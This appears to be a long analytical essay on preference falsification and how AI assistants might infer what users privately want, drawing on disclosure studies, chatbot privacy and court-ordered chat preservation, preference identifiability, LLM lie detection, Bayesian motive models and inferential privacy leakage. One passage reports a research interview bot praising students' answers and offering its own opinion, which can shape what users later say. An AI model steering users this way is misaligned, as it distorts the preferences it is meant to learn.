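People admitted more to computers than to interviewers long before chatbots existed. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more personal information in computerised assessments than in traditional ones. The difference was largest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. People also report more drinking, more drug use and more sexual partners in questionnaires they fill in themselves than in face-to-face interviews. These studies compare the answers people gave, so they measure how much people disclosed and not only how comfortable they felt.

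Answering questions on a computer removes both another person's presence and the belief that someone is judging each answer immediately. An older survey technique removed only that belief by having the interviewer ask a question aloud and the respondent write down the answer and seal it in an envelope. People answered more honestly this way, even though the interviewer was still in the room and they knew someone would eventually read their answers.

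Gratch and colleagues tested the effect of believing that an interviewer is an AI. They used a virtual human, an animated on-screen interviewer that asks questions aloud, and recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview. They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled the interviewer, and others that it was "like a puppet", operated by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. In each group, a program actually ran some of the interviews and a hidden person ran the rest.

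Participants who believed they were talking to a computer said they were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and tried less hard to make a good impression, than those who thought a person was listening. Whether a person or a computer was actually in control affected only how usable they found the system.

Participants reported both effects in questionnaires after the interview, so the results show how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. The researchers analysed only 154 of the 239 participants. They excluded, among others, people who hadn't believed what they were told about the interviewer. This makes sense in a study of belief, but trusting people may react differently from suspicious ones, and the exclusions meant that the two groups were no longer fully random.

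Lucas and colleagues also published a journal article on virtual interviewers. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people in that research felt less afraid and disclosed more openly when they thought they were speaking only to a computer. USC Today describes them as more honest about their symptoms.

When people report symptoms, it is reasonable to treat the more embarrassing answer as the more honest one, because few people invent shameful illnesses. Preferences are harder to judge this way because which answer is embarrassing depends on who is listening. Maya may be embarrassed to tell ambitious colleagues that she wants to stay in her city, but she may also be embarrassed to tell her parents that she wants to leave.

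### What people tell chatbots

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) examines whether people confide more in a chatbot when they see it as non-human but reasoning like them. It analyses a 2025 online survey of 2,400 AI users in Japan by the advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings. Some respondents chose the statement that they needn't worry about what the AI thinks because it isn't human, and some said its logic or thought process resembled their own. Shibuya compared how often each group said they had consulted an AI about matters they couldn't tell other people.

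| How the user saw the AI | Users | Had consulted it about matters they couldn't tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither perception | 1,986 | 176 (8.9%) |
| Similar reasoning only | 262 | 44 (16.8%) |
| Reassuringly non-human only | 91 | 37 (40.7%) |
| Both perceptions | 61 | 32 (52.5%) |

The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 11.35, which is the odds of having confided in the last group divided by the odds in the first. Of the 61 people with both perceptions, 32 had confided and 29 hadn't, so their odds were 32/29, or about 1.10. The odds in the first group were 176/1,810, or about 0.097. Shibuya calls this an eleven-fold increase in likelihood, but it is an increase in odds. People with both perceptions were about six times as likely to have confided as people in the first group.

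Seeing the AI in this way may not be what led them to confide. The ratio is calculated from raw counts and isn't adjusted for age, gender or how heavily people use AI. Shibuya also acknowledges that confiding in an AI may instead lead people to feel that it thinks as they do. The survey format could have contributed too, because people who tick many boxes are more likely to tick both the reason for confiding and the confiding itself.

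The totals are more useful to an assistant than the ratio. Of the 2,400 users, 289 (12%) said they had consulted an AI about something they couldn't tell others, and 176 of those had neither perception. So even among people who use AI, only a minority seem to confide secrets in it. But the question may miss other candid chats. Maya can tell her partner that she wants to stay, so her chat might not count as something she can't tell others, even though she is more candid in it than with her colleagues.

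Interviews give a better sense of why some people relax with an AI. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice bot interviewed 15 students about their use of AI tools, and a researcher then asked them how it had felt. Five said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or evaluated, even though a researcher was on the video call during the bot's interview. No human interviewed them on the same topic, so the study can't show that they revealed more to the bot.

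The same freedom made some students less thorough. One said they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper". But the bot was also a poor interviewer. It asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns, and in 66 it asked several questions at once, of which students often answered only the first. Someone who gives an AI a short answer may have nothing to add, may not feel obliged to explain, or may not have been asked a good question.

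Other people are no more comfortable with an AI than with a person. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of an American survey panel in April 2025. Seventy picked up. Of those, 29 hung up during the introduction, in which the AI identified itself, and 30 finished the survey. A human interviewer later reached 24 of the people who had answered at least one question. Six said they had been more comfortable with the AI than they would be with a person. Nobody had said so after a March test of a clumsier version.

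Those six are hard to generalise from. Some people may have hung up because they dislike talking to machines, and nobody asked them. The human interviewer may also have biased the answers, since it's a little rude to tell a person you'd rather talk to a machine. Some of the researchers work for the company that built the system. The researchers noticed a couple of respondents giving the same answer to a series of questions without hearing them out, and suspect that people feel less accountable to an AI. If they are right, lower pressure can make answers more careless as well as more candid.

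How comfortable people feel is also a poor guide to how much they have revealed. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews, including any use they had hidden. Afterwards, 66 people submitted their transcripts unchanged and 62 could edit theirs freely. The other 60 could edit with help from an AI that highlighted identifying details, such as names, places and dates, and suggested vaguer replacements.

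Editing with AI help removed 41.2% of the identifying details, while free editing increased them by 2.6% because some people added to their answers. Yet the three groups reported similar comfort with sharing information with the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that many people hadn't noticed how much they were revealing, or left the transcript as it was because that took no effort.

Participants who edited their transcripts could have kept the originals from the researchers and still received full payment, but all of them agreed to share both versions. They may have trusted the researchers, or cared less about the details they had removed than the edits suggest. The study measured identifying details, not preferences, and had no human interviewer for comparison. It does show that someone can feel at ease with a chatbot without having thought about what they are telling it.

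### When the AI is the audience

Shibuya's respondents who didn't worry about what the AI thought presumably didn't expect it to decide anything about them, as an AI assessing job applicants might. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research in PNAS by Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse on how people present themselves when they know an AI will assess them. They try to seem more analytical and less intuitive than they do for a human recruiter, because they believe an AI values analytical thinking most. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* reports that the research included twelve studies with 13,342 participants, covering real job applications as well as online experiments.

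The weighted-average formula from earlier can show how people might answer an AI less truthfully than a person because they think it favors a different answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant's real reliance on intuition is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. She thinks a human recruiter hopes for about 60, so she says 60 however much she wants to please him. She thinks an AI favors 20, so with an audience weight of 1, she tells it (60 + 20) / 2 = 40.

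A hiring AI acts for an employer, so these studies don't show that people try to impress an AI that has no power over them. They are still relevant to Maya if her firm provides her assistant. If she suspects that it rates her commitment or passes on impressions to her manager, she may write to it much as she speaks in meetings. Her private chat would then repeat her public stance, and the assistant could wrongly take this as confirmation that she means it.

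People also adjust their behaviour for systems that learn from them rather than grade them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so any differences between the groups came from what the researchers had told them.

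Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told a third group nothing about how it learned. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. After adjusting for behavior in the first session, the first group rated about three more songs than the third group, and the second group about three fewer.

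Participants who heard only about listening time used the like button less, and they seem to have done so because they thought the algorithm would ignore it. A desire to do what the researchers seemed to want could explain why people used the button more after hearing that it mattered. It explains this drop less well, because the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes.

Cen and colleagues also varied what participants stood to gain. Half expected personal recommendations at the end of the study, and the rest thought the researchers were studying the general population's tastes. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped more within the first five seconds. They appear to have given up some enjoyment during the session to teach the algorithm what they liked.

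In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this sort of thing on real platforms. Some ignored content they enjoyed because they didn't want to see too much of it later. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

None of this has to be preference falsification, because the participants weren't responding to social pressure. They resemble a strategic voter who supports candidate B because A can't win. Many were trying to help the algorithm understand them. Even a person who ignores a favourite song may be expressing a real preference, since they can want to hear it once without wanting many more like it.

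Strategic behaviour still misleads a system that treats every click as a sincere preference. A person whose taste in music hasn't changed may press the like button twice as often, or hardly at all, depending on what she believes about the algorithm. Maya might search for her notice period in a private browsing window because she doesn't want advertisements for recruiters. Her ordinary search history would then suggest that she isn't thinking of refusing the move.

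### Candid words that aren't wishes

Suppose Maya owns her assistant, trusts it completely, and has no interest in steering it. This removes her main reasons to mislead it, but much of what she types still won't describe what she wants.

Some of it may be venting. After a bad meeting, she might write that she would rather resign than spend a week in the new office. She means it as she types, with no audience to impress, but she wouldn't resign if given the chance. What people say unobserved in a bad mood can differ from what they would choose. Shibuya's measure of how deeply people disclose counts emotional venting as one of its four signs of depth, alongside trust, a sense of security and confiding what one can't tell others. That is sensible in a study of disclosure, but it means someone can score highly for depth because of feelings that pass within hours.

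People also use chats to try out ideas. When Daniel asks what his budget would look like without his donations, he may be preparing to stop giving, but he may equally be checking that he can afford to continue or wondering how much a friend saves by not giving. An assistant that treats each question as a wish will make its worst mistakes with undecided people, because they have more need to explore alternatives than people who know what they want.

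Role-play can produce convincing evidence of preferences that nobody holds. Maya could ask the assistant to play her manager while she practises an angry refusal and then a grateful acceptance, to see which feels better. The transcript would contain a passionate statement of each position. A novelist who wants a plausible villain could send an assistant the same request as the landlord, and so could someone from a tenants' group who wants to learn how landlords disguise discrimination. The assistant should refuse them too, since usable criteria could reach a real landlord, but it shouldn't conclude that the person asking is prejudiced.

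Some people ask on someone else's behalf. A woman researching how to leave a job may be helping her sister. Two people may also share an account, so that their combined history seems to come from one very inconsistent person. Users often have no reason to explain these situations, because the answer is useful to them either way.

People also choose what to tell an assistant based on the output they want. Maya might say that she has definitely decided to stay because she wants a firm letter to compare with a softer one, not because she wants to impress anyone. Participants in the music experiment similarly used the like button to get better recommendations.

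The AI's replies can also make it harder to tell what people think. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their bot often praised the content of students' answers as well as the effort. When one student described how companies might use AI for training, the bot gave its own opinion, replying that this "could definitely speed up learning processes", although its job was to collect the student's. If Maya's assistant endorsed a passing doubt she expressed about the move, any later agreement from her would be partly a response to the assistant.

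### How private the chats are

How freely people speak depends on how private they believe a conversation is, and they can be wrong about that. In the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, some participants who thought they were talking to a computer were talking to a hidden operator. To explain why people answer computers more honestly, Weisband and Kiesler described "an illusion of privacy" and the impression that responses disappear into the machine.

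Responses to a chatbot usually go to a company's servers. Li and colleagues told their participants that OpenAI, whose models ran the interview, would store the data for up to 30 days and wouldn't use it to train models. The researchers kept their own encrypted copies. A person using a consumer chatbot may have agreed to quite different terms. A chatbot with a memory also has to keep some of what people tell it for as long as the memory is meant to last.

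A court order can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended later that year, but the court then ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers a large sample of conversations with identifying details removed. The users in that sample weren't parties to the case and had no reason to expect lawyers to read their chats.

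Removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking. Maya could mention in her chat a new office, a two-year lease and a partner she has described as excited about the move. A colleague would recognise her from those details, even though a stranger would not.

People who work for the chatbot's provider may read some chats too, for example to check the quality of answers or investigate misuse. If Maya uses an account that her employer manages, the employer may also be able to get the record. Some of the disabled users Taheri and colleagues interviewed already held back with the company in mind.

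An assistant therefore can't tell how candid a chat is without knowing who the user thinks can read it. If Maya thinks her firm reads the log, her silence about the move is weak evidence of what she wants. If she wrongly thinks nobody can read it, her request for help with refusing is much better evidence, but she has unknowingly taken a risk. Users may become more guarded if the provider explains clearly who can read their chats. The provider should explain anyway, because otherwise the assistant learns the most from users who don't understand what they are exposing.

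## Can an AI tell which signal shows the private preference?

Suppose Maya's assistant has both her public statement and something she typed in private, and the two disagree. Whether it should believe the private one, as seems natural, depends on how much pressure she felt in each setting. Different assumptions about that pressure lead to very different conclusions about what she wants.

### One statement, many preferences

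In the invented example from earlier, Maya publicly put her wish to stay in her city at 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, when she thought her colleagues expected 20. Rearranging the weighted-average formula gives her private preference as

x = 35 + b(35 − 20) = 35 + 15b

where b is the audience weight. If b is 0, she means what she said and x is 35. If b is 1, x is 50 and she is halfway up the scale. If b is 3, x is 80 and she badly wants to stay. All three fit her statement exactly. It excludes only values below 35, because colleagues who expected 20 can't have pushed her answer up.

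Now suppose she tells the assistant in a private chat that she is at 60. She may feel some pressure there too, so let c be the audience weight in the chat, and assume for now that she still has her colleagues' 20 in mind. Then

x = 60 + c(60 − 20) = 60 + 40c

The assistant has two equations and three unknowns. If it knows that the chat's audience weight is a sixth of the public one, it can replace c with b/6. Solving the equations then gives b = 3, c = 0.5 and x = 80. If it instead assumes that the chat has no audience, c is 0 and x is 60. This estimate is 20 points too low, but the assistant can't detect the error because a preference of 60 with a public audience weight of 1⅔ fits both statements exactly.

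| Chat's audience weight as a share of the public one | Inferred private preference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1/10 | 69 |
| 1/6 | 80 |
| 1/5 | 89 |

So a second setting helps only if the assistant assumes something about the pressure in each setting and knows what Maya thinks each audience wants to hear. If she believes the assistant sympathises with her and hopes for 100, the same ratio of a sixth puts her private preference at about 52.

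The algebra also assumes that Maya wanted the same thing on both occasions. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) notes that in some models of private and expressed opinion, the private opinion is fixed. If a quarrel with a colleague changed what Maya wanted between the meeting and the chat, the two equations describe different preferences, and solving them together gives a number that matches neither.

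Collecting statements from more settings doesn't solve the problem, because each new setting adds an equation and at least one new unknown. It is more useful to compare what someone tells two audiences whose opinions matter equally to her but whose expectations differ. Suppose Maya also speaks to a second group, and cares as much about its opinion as the first group's. She thinks this group expects 60, and tells them 65. The expectation is 40 higher than the first group's and her statement is 30 higher, so the audience accounts for three-quarters of what she says. That makes b equal to 3 and x equal to 80, without assuming that she speaks freely anywhere. But the assistant still has to know what she thinks each group expects and that she cares equally about both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that many sets of goals can explain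 the same behaviour, and narrowing them down takes extra environments or added restrictions.

Pressure can also change what a statement reveals without changing anyone's mind. *Moral Inversion* (2026) studies cases where everyone knows that people gain something by endorsing a view. The gain doesn't change their private information, but it changes what later observers can learn from their endorsements. If Maya's firm quietly began paying volunteers a bonus, an assistant that didn't know about it would take her enthusiasm too seriously.

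### Goals and the way people pursue them

It is no surprise that two numbers can't settle three unknowns. But even a complete record of Maya's behaviour would leave her preference open, according to a result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function, R, which gives the value to that person of each action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the behaviour, then

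p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner turns those goals into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce that behaviour.

Even a full record of what Maya would say to every audience therefore wouldn't show whether she wants to stay but gives way to her colleagues, or wants to move, says so in public, and loses her nerve whenever she is alone.

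Most people would find the second explanation far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. For example, Maya might have no goals and just do what she does. Or she might want, at every moment, exactly the action she takes, and never make a mistake. The program for either explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any correct explanation has to reproduce anyway.

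Worse, every sensible explanation has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose Maya wants to stay and pursues that wish in a certain imperfect way. If we reverse both the wish and the way she pursues it, the two reversals cancel out and her behaviour is the same. The program for the reversed explanation is hardly longer, so choosing the simplest explanation can't even tell us whether she wants to stay or go.

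They illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does have them. She takes the same action in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

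In practice, we could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that anyone who interprets her play that way already assumes a good deal about how people pursue what they want. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People share many of these assumptions, which explains why we often agree about what somebody wants.

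Part of their argument is less secure. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. Their reason is that it has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. The length of a program also depends on the computer language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is short, but they would have to know that account already.

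*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains a related problem in economics: different combinations of rewards, beliefs and concern for the future can lead to the same choices. Maya may have renewed her lease because she wants to stay, because she thinks the new office will never open, or because she isn't worried now about the cost of breaking the lease next year. Researchers can sometimes treat one of these factors as known. For example, a player who is serving presumably wants to win, so researchers can infer from her choices what she believes about her opponent. The assistant can't treat Maya's wishes as known, because they are what it is trying to find out.

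The result means that the assistant can't learn from Maya's behaviour alone whether common assumptions about people are right, such as the assumption that they speak more freely in private. But a language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions, so it may often guess what Maya wants as well as a friend would.

### The alien who trusts speeches

Armstrong also imagines an alien who studies humans and notices that we speak differently in public than in private, and differently when calm than when emotional. Members of her own species say what they really mean in public, under strong emotion, so she concludes that humans do too.

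She finds plenty of support for her theory. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so their conduct matches the praise better than the mockery. She decides that the mockery is a hypocritical ritual, perhaps a way of bonding. When some people calmly write that strong emotion is authentic, she takes this as accidental honesty. Both public and private speech are full of contradictions, and she has theories to explain them.

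If we followed our instinct to take her aside and calmly explain her mistake, she would politely agree and change nothing, because she already believes that calm, private statements carry no weight. If we corrected her in a passionate public speech, she would hear other passionate speeches that contradicted ours, and ours would sound odd because we had planned it calmly beforehand. She might add a rule that public speeches expressing calm, private opinions are inauthentic too. That rule would be true, but it would make her overall theory harder to correct.

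Maya's assistant could get stuck in the same way. If it decides that she tells it whatever her firm wants to hear, even in private, it will discount her words when she says she has thought it over and does want to move. Her calm tone and the lack of other listeners won't change its mind, because it already believes she hides her preference even when she is calm and no one else is listening.

The alien is right about some humans. Some people use excitement to say things they would otherwise hold back, and a quiet man may mean the toast he gives at a wedding more than anything he has said at home. An assistant that always trusted calm private messages would misread him, though it would misread people less often than the alien does.

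The alien could test her theory by finding a fact that people have reason to lie about and seeing whether they tell the truth more often in public or in private. She could then check their statements against the world instead of against one another. This would show her only where people are more honest about facts, and she would still have to assume that they are more honest about their wishes in the same setting.

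### A lie detector trained on facts

Armstrong has proposed making that assumption deliberately. His post *Using lying to detect human values* suggests training an AI to detect lies about facts, which people can check, and then giving it many statements about morals, values and preferences. Statements that look like lies would count as poor evidence of what the speaker values.

Armstrong begins with a familiar case in which a person claims a value he plainly doesn't hold, and his grimaces and hesitation give him away. This is puzzling if nobody can check another person's values even in principle. He explains it by saying that we each have a model of our own values and use it to interpret other people too. Our values therefore feel like facts to us, and lying about them produces the same signs as lying about facts.

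A commenter on the post raises a serious objection. The commenter had mostly seen people who sincerely believed they were kind or loved animals, and didn't notice how their behaviour contradicted this. A lie detector wouldn't flag any of them. It also wouldn't flag the would-be volunteer from earlier, or anyone who has come to hold a preference they once faked. At best, it could find people who know they are misrepresenting themselves. That includes Maya, and the landlord if he endorses equal treatment without meaning it, but perhaps not Daniel, who may have meant his pledge when he made it.

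Even conscious liars may not give themselves away in the same way on every subject. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) compared true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. Concrete wording was the clearest sign of truth in statements about plans, but of deception in statements about opinions. A detector that had learned from plans to trust concrete wording would therefore mistake a sign of deception for a sign of truth when judging opinions. When Maya says she would gladly relocate, she is describing both a plan and how she feels about it, so it isn't obvious which kind of statement she is making.

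Lies about one's own beliefs may leave hardly any trace in writing. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a given claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not it was true, so someone who sincerely believed the camel claim wasn't lying. This is closer to preference falsification than most lie-detection research because it defines deception as a mismatch between what people think and what they write.

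The researchers looked for the usual signs of deception, such as fewer uses of "I", less detail and simpler sentences. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of their three collections of arguments, two in German and one in English. The AI models did little better than chance. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5, the language models scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with their best prompts, apart from one score inflated because the model labeled everything deceptive.

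With simple prompts, the language models tended to believe everyone. They often took a stated personal conviction as evidence of sincerity, so they would treat Maya's "gladly" as a sign that she meant it. Telling the smaller models to reason step by step made them tend to suspect everyone instead. Larger models were not much more accurate.

These results don't rule out Armstrong's proposal. The participants had nothing to lose by lying, while Maya has a career at stake. Research suggests that higher stakes produce clearer signs when people meet face to face. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones might do better. The test also used only text, without the grimaces and hesitation that Armstrong started from, though text is most of what an assistant has.

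The same models did much better on some older collections. A trained model scored close to 0.8 on one set, also used by Loconte and colleagues, of true and feigned opinions about subjects such as abortion. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the model had learned patterns in how that set was written that had little to do with lying. A developer who tested a detector only on such a collection would greatly overestimate how well it works.

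### Weighing several motives at once

An assistant can consider several explanations and adjust the probability of each without having to decide whether Maya is lying. A Bayesian model starts by giving every possible set of motives a probability, called a prior. It then calculates how likely the observed choice would be under each set, and raises the probability of the sets that made the choice likely.

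Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, built a Utility Bayesian Model of how people learn what others care about. One player chooses between two options, each of which gives some points to her and some to another player, who can't respond. In a simplified form, the model gives each option the value

U = s × (own points) + a × (other's points) − e × (points behind) − g × (points ahead)

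Here s measures self-interest, a altruism, e envy, and g guilt about being ahead. If U(A) and U(B) are the values of the two options, the chance that she picks A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)) / τ))

so she usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't. A larger τ makes her choices more random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks three kinds of chooser are equally likely. All three have a self-interest of 1. The selfish one cares only about her own points. The generous one values the other player's points as much as her own. The guilty one ignores the other player's points but loses two-thirds of a point for each point she is ahead. Let τ be 1.

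The chooser could take 4 points and leave the other player 1, but she picks 3 each. A generous or guilty chooser values 3 each by one point more than the alternative, so either would have a 73% chance of picking it, while a selfish chooser would have a 27% chance. The observer now puts the generous and guilty explanations at 42% each and the selfish one at 16%. The observer can't tell generosity from guilt by this choice, because both made it equally likely.

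In the next round, she turns down 3 each to take 2 for herself and give the other player 5. Guilt about being ahead can't explain this, since she wasn't ahead. The observer now puts generosity at 67%, guilt at 24% and selfishness at 9%.

A fourth kind of chooser wants to look generous. While anyone is watching, she does exactly what the generous chooser does, so even after a thousand rounds the observer's odds between the two would be unchanged from the prior. A round in which she thought nobody was watching might distinguish them, but the observer would have to know that she thought so. The same problem arose with Maya's private chat.

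Stanley and colleagues set aside reputation, self-image and social norms to study what people want for themselves and others. This is sensible for studying sharing, but it leaves out the main motives for preference falsification. To add those motives to the model, an assistant would also have to specify which settings have an audience and how much the audience matters.

Priors can also be wrong. The participants who predicted other people's choices initially expected them to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers' decisions showed the reverse. An assistant that took its priors from human intuition would have started with the same mistake. Repeated observation can correct that kind of error, because envy and guilt lead to different choices, but it can't correct a wrong prior about whether someone is generous or only wants to look generous.

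Other Bayesian models allow for weakness of will and ignorance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats every choice as what the person wants, apart from random error, may predict the smoking well but still misidentify what the person values.

Their model includes temptation by giving a reward more weight when it is close. When a simulated agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, the model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. An agent with that preference might set out for the café but give in when it passed the doughnut shop. A version without temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random.

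By this reasoning, Daniel might still prefer to give even if he skipped his donation in two months out of three. But if a modeller replaced temptation with social pressure, the agent might have gone to the café to impress other diners, and Daniel might have given in the third month because a friend asked about his pledge. The doughnuts and the unspent money would then show what each really wanted. The observations are the same in both models, so the inferred preference depends on which weakness the modeller included.

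Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain similar behaviour. When people had already seen the agent choose the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation for a later stop at the doughnut shop. This suggests that the model's inferences are much like ours. The result can't show that our shared assumptions are correct, and people disagree about those assumptions more when the choice involves charity than when it involves doughnuts.

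### What people leave out

Maya's statements and choices are only part of the evidence, because she also decides what not to say. Suppose she has an opinion on ten aspects of the move, from the salary to the weather. She likes three and dislikes seven, but mentions only the three she likes in the team chat. An assistant that averaged her remarks would conclude she likes everything about the move.

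The assistant could correct this if it knew that she keeps quiet about what she dislikes, because it could then count her seven silences as objections. But a colleague might mention the same three advantages and say nothing about the other seven because she has never thought about them. Their records would be identical, so the assistant has to know the reason for the silence before it can use it.

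In *What People Almost Did*, Kim and Boggust (2026) discuss this problem in simulations that use language models to imitate people. In one example, a teenager drafts a post about a bad day, worries that two friends will share it, and deletes it, while another teenager never thinks of posting. A simulation in which neither posts is accurate about their behaviour but may be wrong about their reasons. In another example, two pregnant women miss an automated health call, one because she shares a phone and the other because she distrusts the caller. Calling again at a better time might help the first woman but not the second.

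An assistant built into an email program might see more evidence than a simulation provides. If Maya starts a message to her manager with "I've been having second thoughts" and deletes it, she has at least considered refusing. But she may have deleted it because she was afraid, changed her mind, or decided to raise the matter in person. She also deleted it so that nobody would read it, which is a strong reason for the assistant not to use it.

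How much a silence reveals depends on how often people would be silent anyway. Suppose 60% of reluctant employees would leave the relocation form unopened for three weeks, and 40% of willing employees would do the same because they were busy. If the assistant had thought Maya equally likely to be reluctant or willing, the unopened form would raise the chance that she is reluctant from 50% to 60%. In a busier month, when 60% of willing employees would also leave the form unopened, that chance would stay at 50%.

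Asking people for their reasons gives better evidence than guessing, but Kim and Boggust note that social desirability affects those answers too and that people have only partial access to their own thinking. They also warn that knowledge of why people stay silent can be used against those people. A platform that learns how fear of judgement leads to self-censorship could make posting safer or suppress posts more efficiently. Maya's firm could likewise make refusing easier or harder if it knew why staff hesitate.

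### What a flag is worth

Suppose someone builds a detector that works fairly well despite all this. In this invented example, 10% of users are falsifying a preference. The detector flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the other users.

Of 1,000 users, 100 are falsifying and 900 are not. The detector flags 80 of the first group and 135 of the second, or 215 in all. The chance that a flagged user is really falsifying a preference is

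80 / 215 = 37%

So most of the people it flags are sincere, even though it catches four out of five falsifiers. This happens because sincere users outnumber falsifiers nine to one. A flag still raises the probability that someone is falsifying from 10% to 37%. For someone without a flag, the probability falls to 20 in 785, or about 2.5%.

The chance that a flagged user is falsifying their preferences depends heavily on how common falsification is. It would be 10% if 2% of users were falsifying, and 70% if 30% were. Measured rates of misreporting vary widely between topics and countries, so an assistant should give the same flag more weight in some conversations than in others.

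Assuming 80% accuracy may also be optimistic. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, had people write true or false accounts of their weekend plans. Their software classified more than 80% of the writers correctly in the first experiment, but only 63% in an independent sample. If the hypothetical detector caught 63% of falsifiers and wrongly flagged 37% of everyone else, only about 16% of the people it flagged would be falsifiers.

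The detector's mistakes may also fall mainly on particular groups. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research suggesting that people communicating in a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts, which can resemble deceptive speech even when they are true. The same might happen in writing. Suppose the detector still caught 80% of falsifiers among people writing in a second language but wrongly flagged 40% of the sincere writers. With the same 10% rate of falsification, a flagged person in this group would have an 18% chance of being a falsifier. An assistant that assumed a 37% chance for everyone flagged would be unfairly suspicious of them.

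Even a correct flag would show the assistant only that 35 is not Maya's private preference, not whether that preference is 50 or 80. Whether the assistant should ask her is a separate question.

The AI might wait for more evidence instead, but the detector's mistakes on two messages probably wouldn't be independent. If the detector flags Maya because she writes stiffly, it will flag her next message for the same reason, and the second flag will add almost nothing. If the mistakes were independent, two flags would raise the probability to 76%.

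An assistant with a memory can make this error without seeing a second message. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, point out that copying a claim through five summaries does not necessarily create five independent sources. Suppose the assistant notes after one flag that Maya seems reluctant to move, then repeats the note in its summary of the month. When it later reads both, it may become more confident that she is reluctant, although both record the same guess from one flag.

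## Can an assistant act on a secret without revealing it?

The best rule seemed to be that once Maya has told her assistant what she wants, it should use the preference without disclosing it. This is easy when only she sees the result, as with a refusal she hasn't sent. It is harder when her employer can see what the assistant does, because an assistant that acts on her wish to stay behaves differently from one that hasn't been told about it, and her employer may notice.

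### A refrigerator for insulin

Most privacy tests for assistants look for direct leakage, where the assistant states a secret outright. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests for inferential leakage, where someone can work out the secret from clues. In one example, an assistant arranges a hotel for a user with diabetes. If it asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, the coordinator can guess the condition. If it only asks whether the rooms have refrigerators, the user can still store her insulin, and the coordinator learns very little because people want refrigerators for many reasons.

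A worked example shows how an assistant can reveal a secret without stating it. A coordinator asks Paula, a fictional employee, whether she can attend a conference and whether the hotel should know about any special needs. Her assistant has 30 notes about her, three of which concern type 1 diabetes. Its reply mentions a meeting that clashes with checkout, which the coordinator needs to know, but also asks for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". Although the reply never mentions diabetes, a second model that saw only the reply guessed diabetes first.

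The full test combines 10 invented people, 10 sensitive attributes (health conditions, religions and money troubles) and 10 routine tasks, such as booking a room or ordering a meal. Removing implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, leaves 950 instances. Huang and colleagues measured leakage only in instances where the assistant could do the task without meeting any need stated in the sensitive notes.

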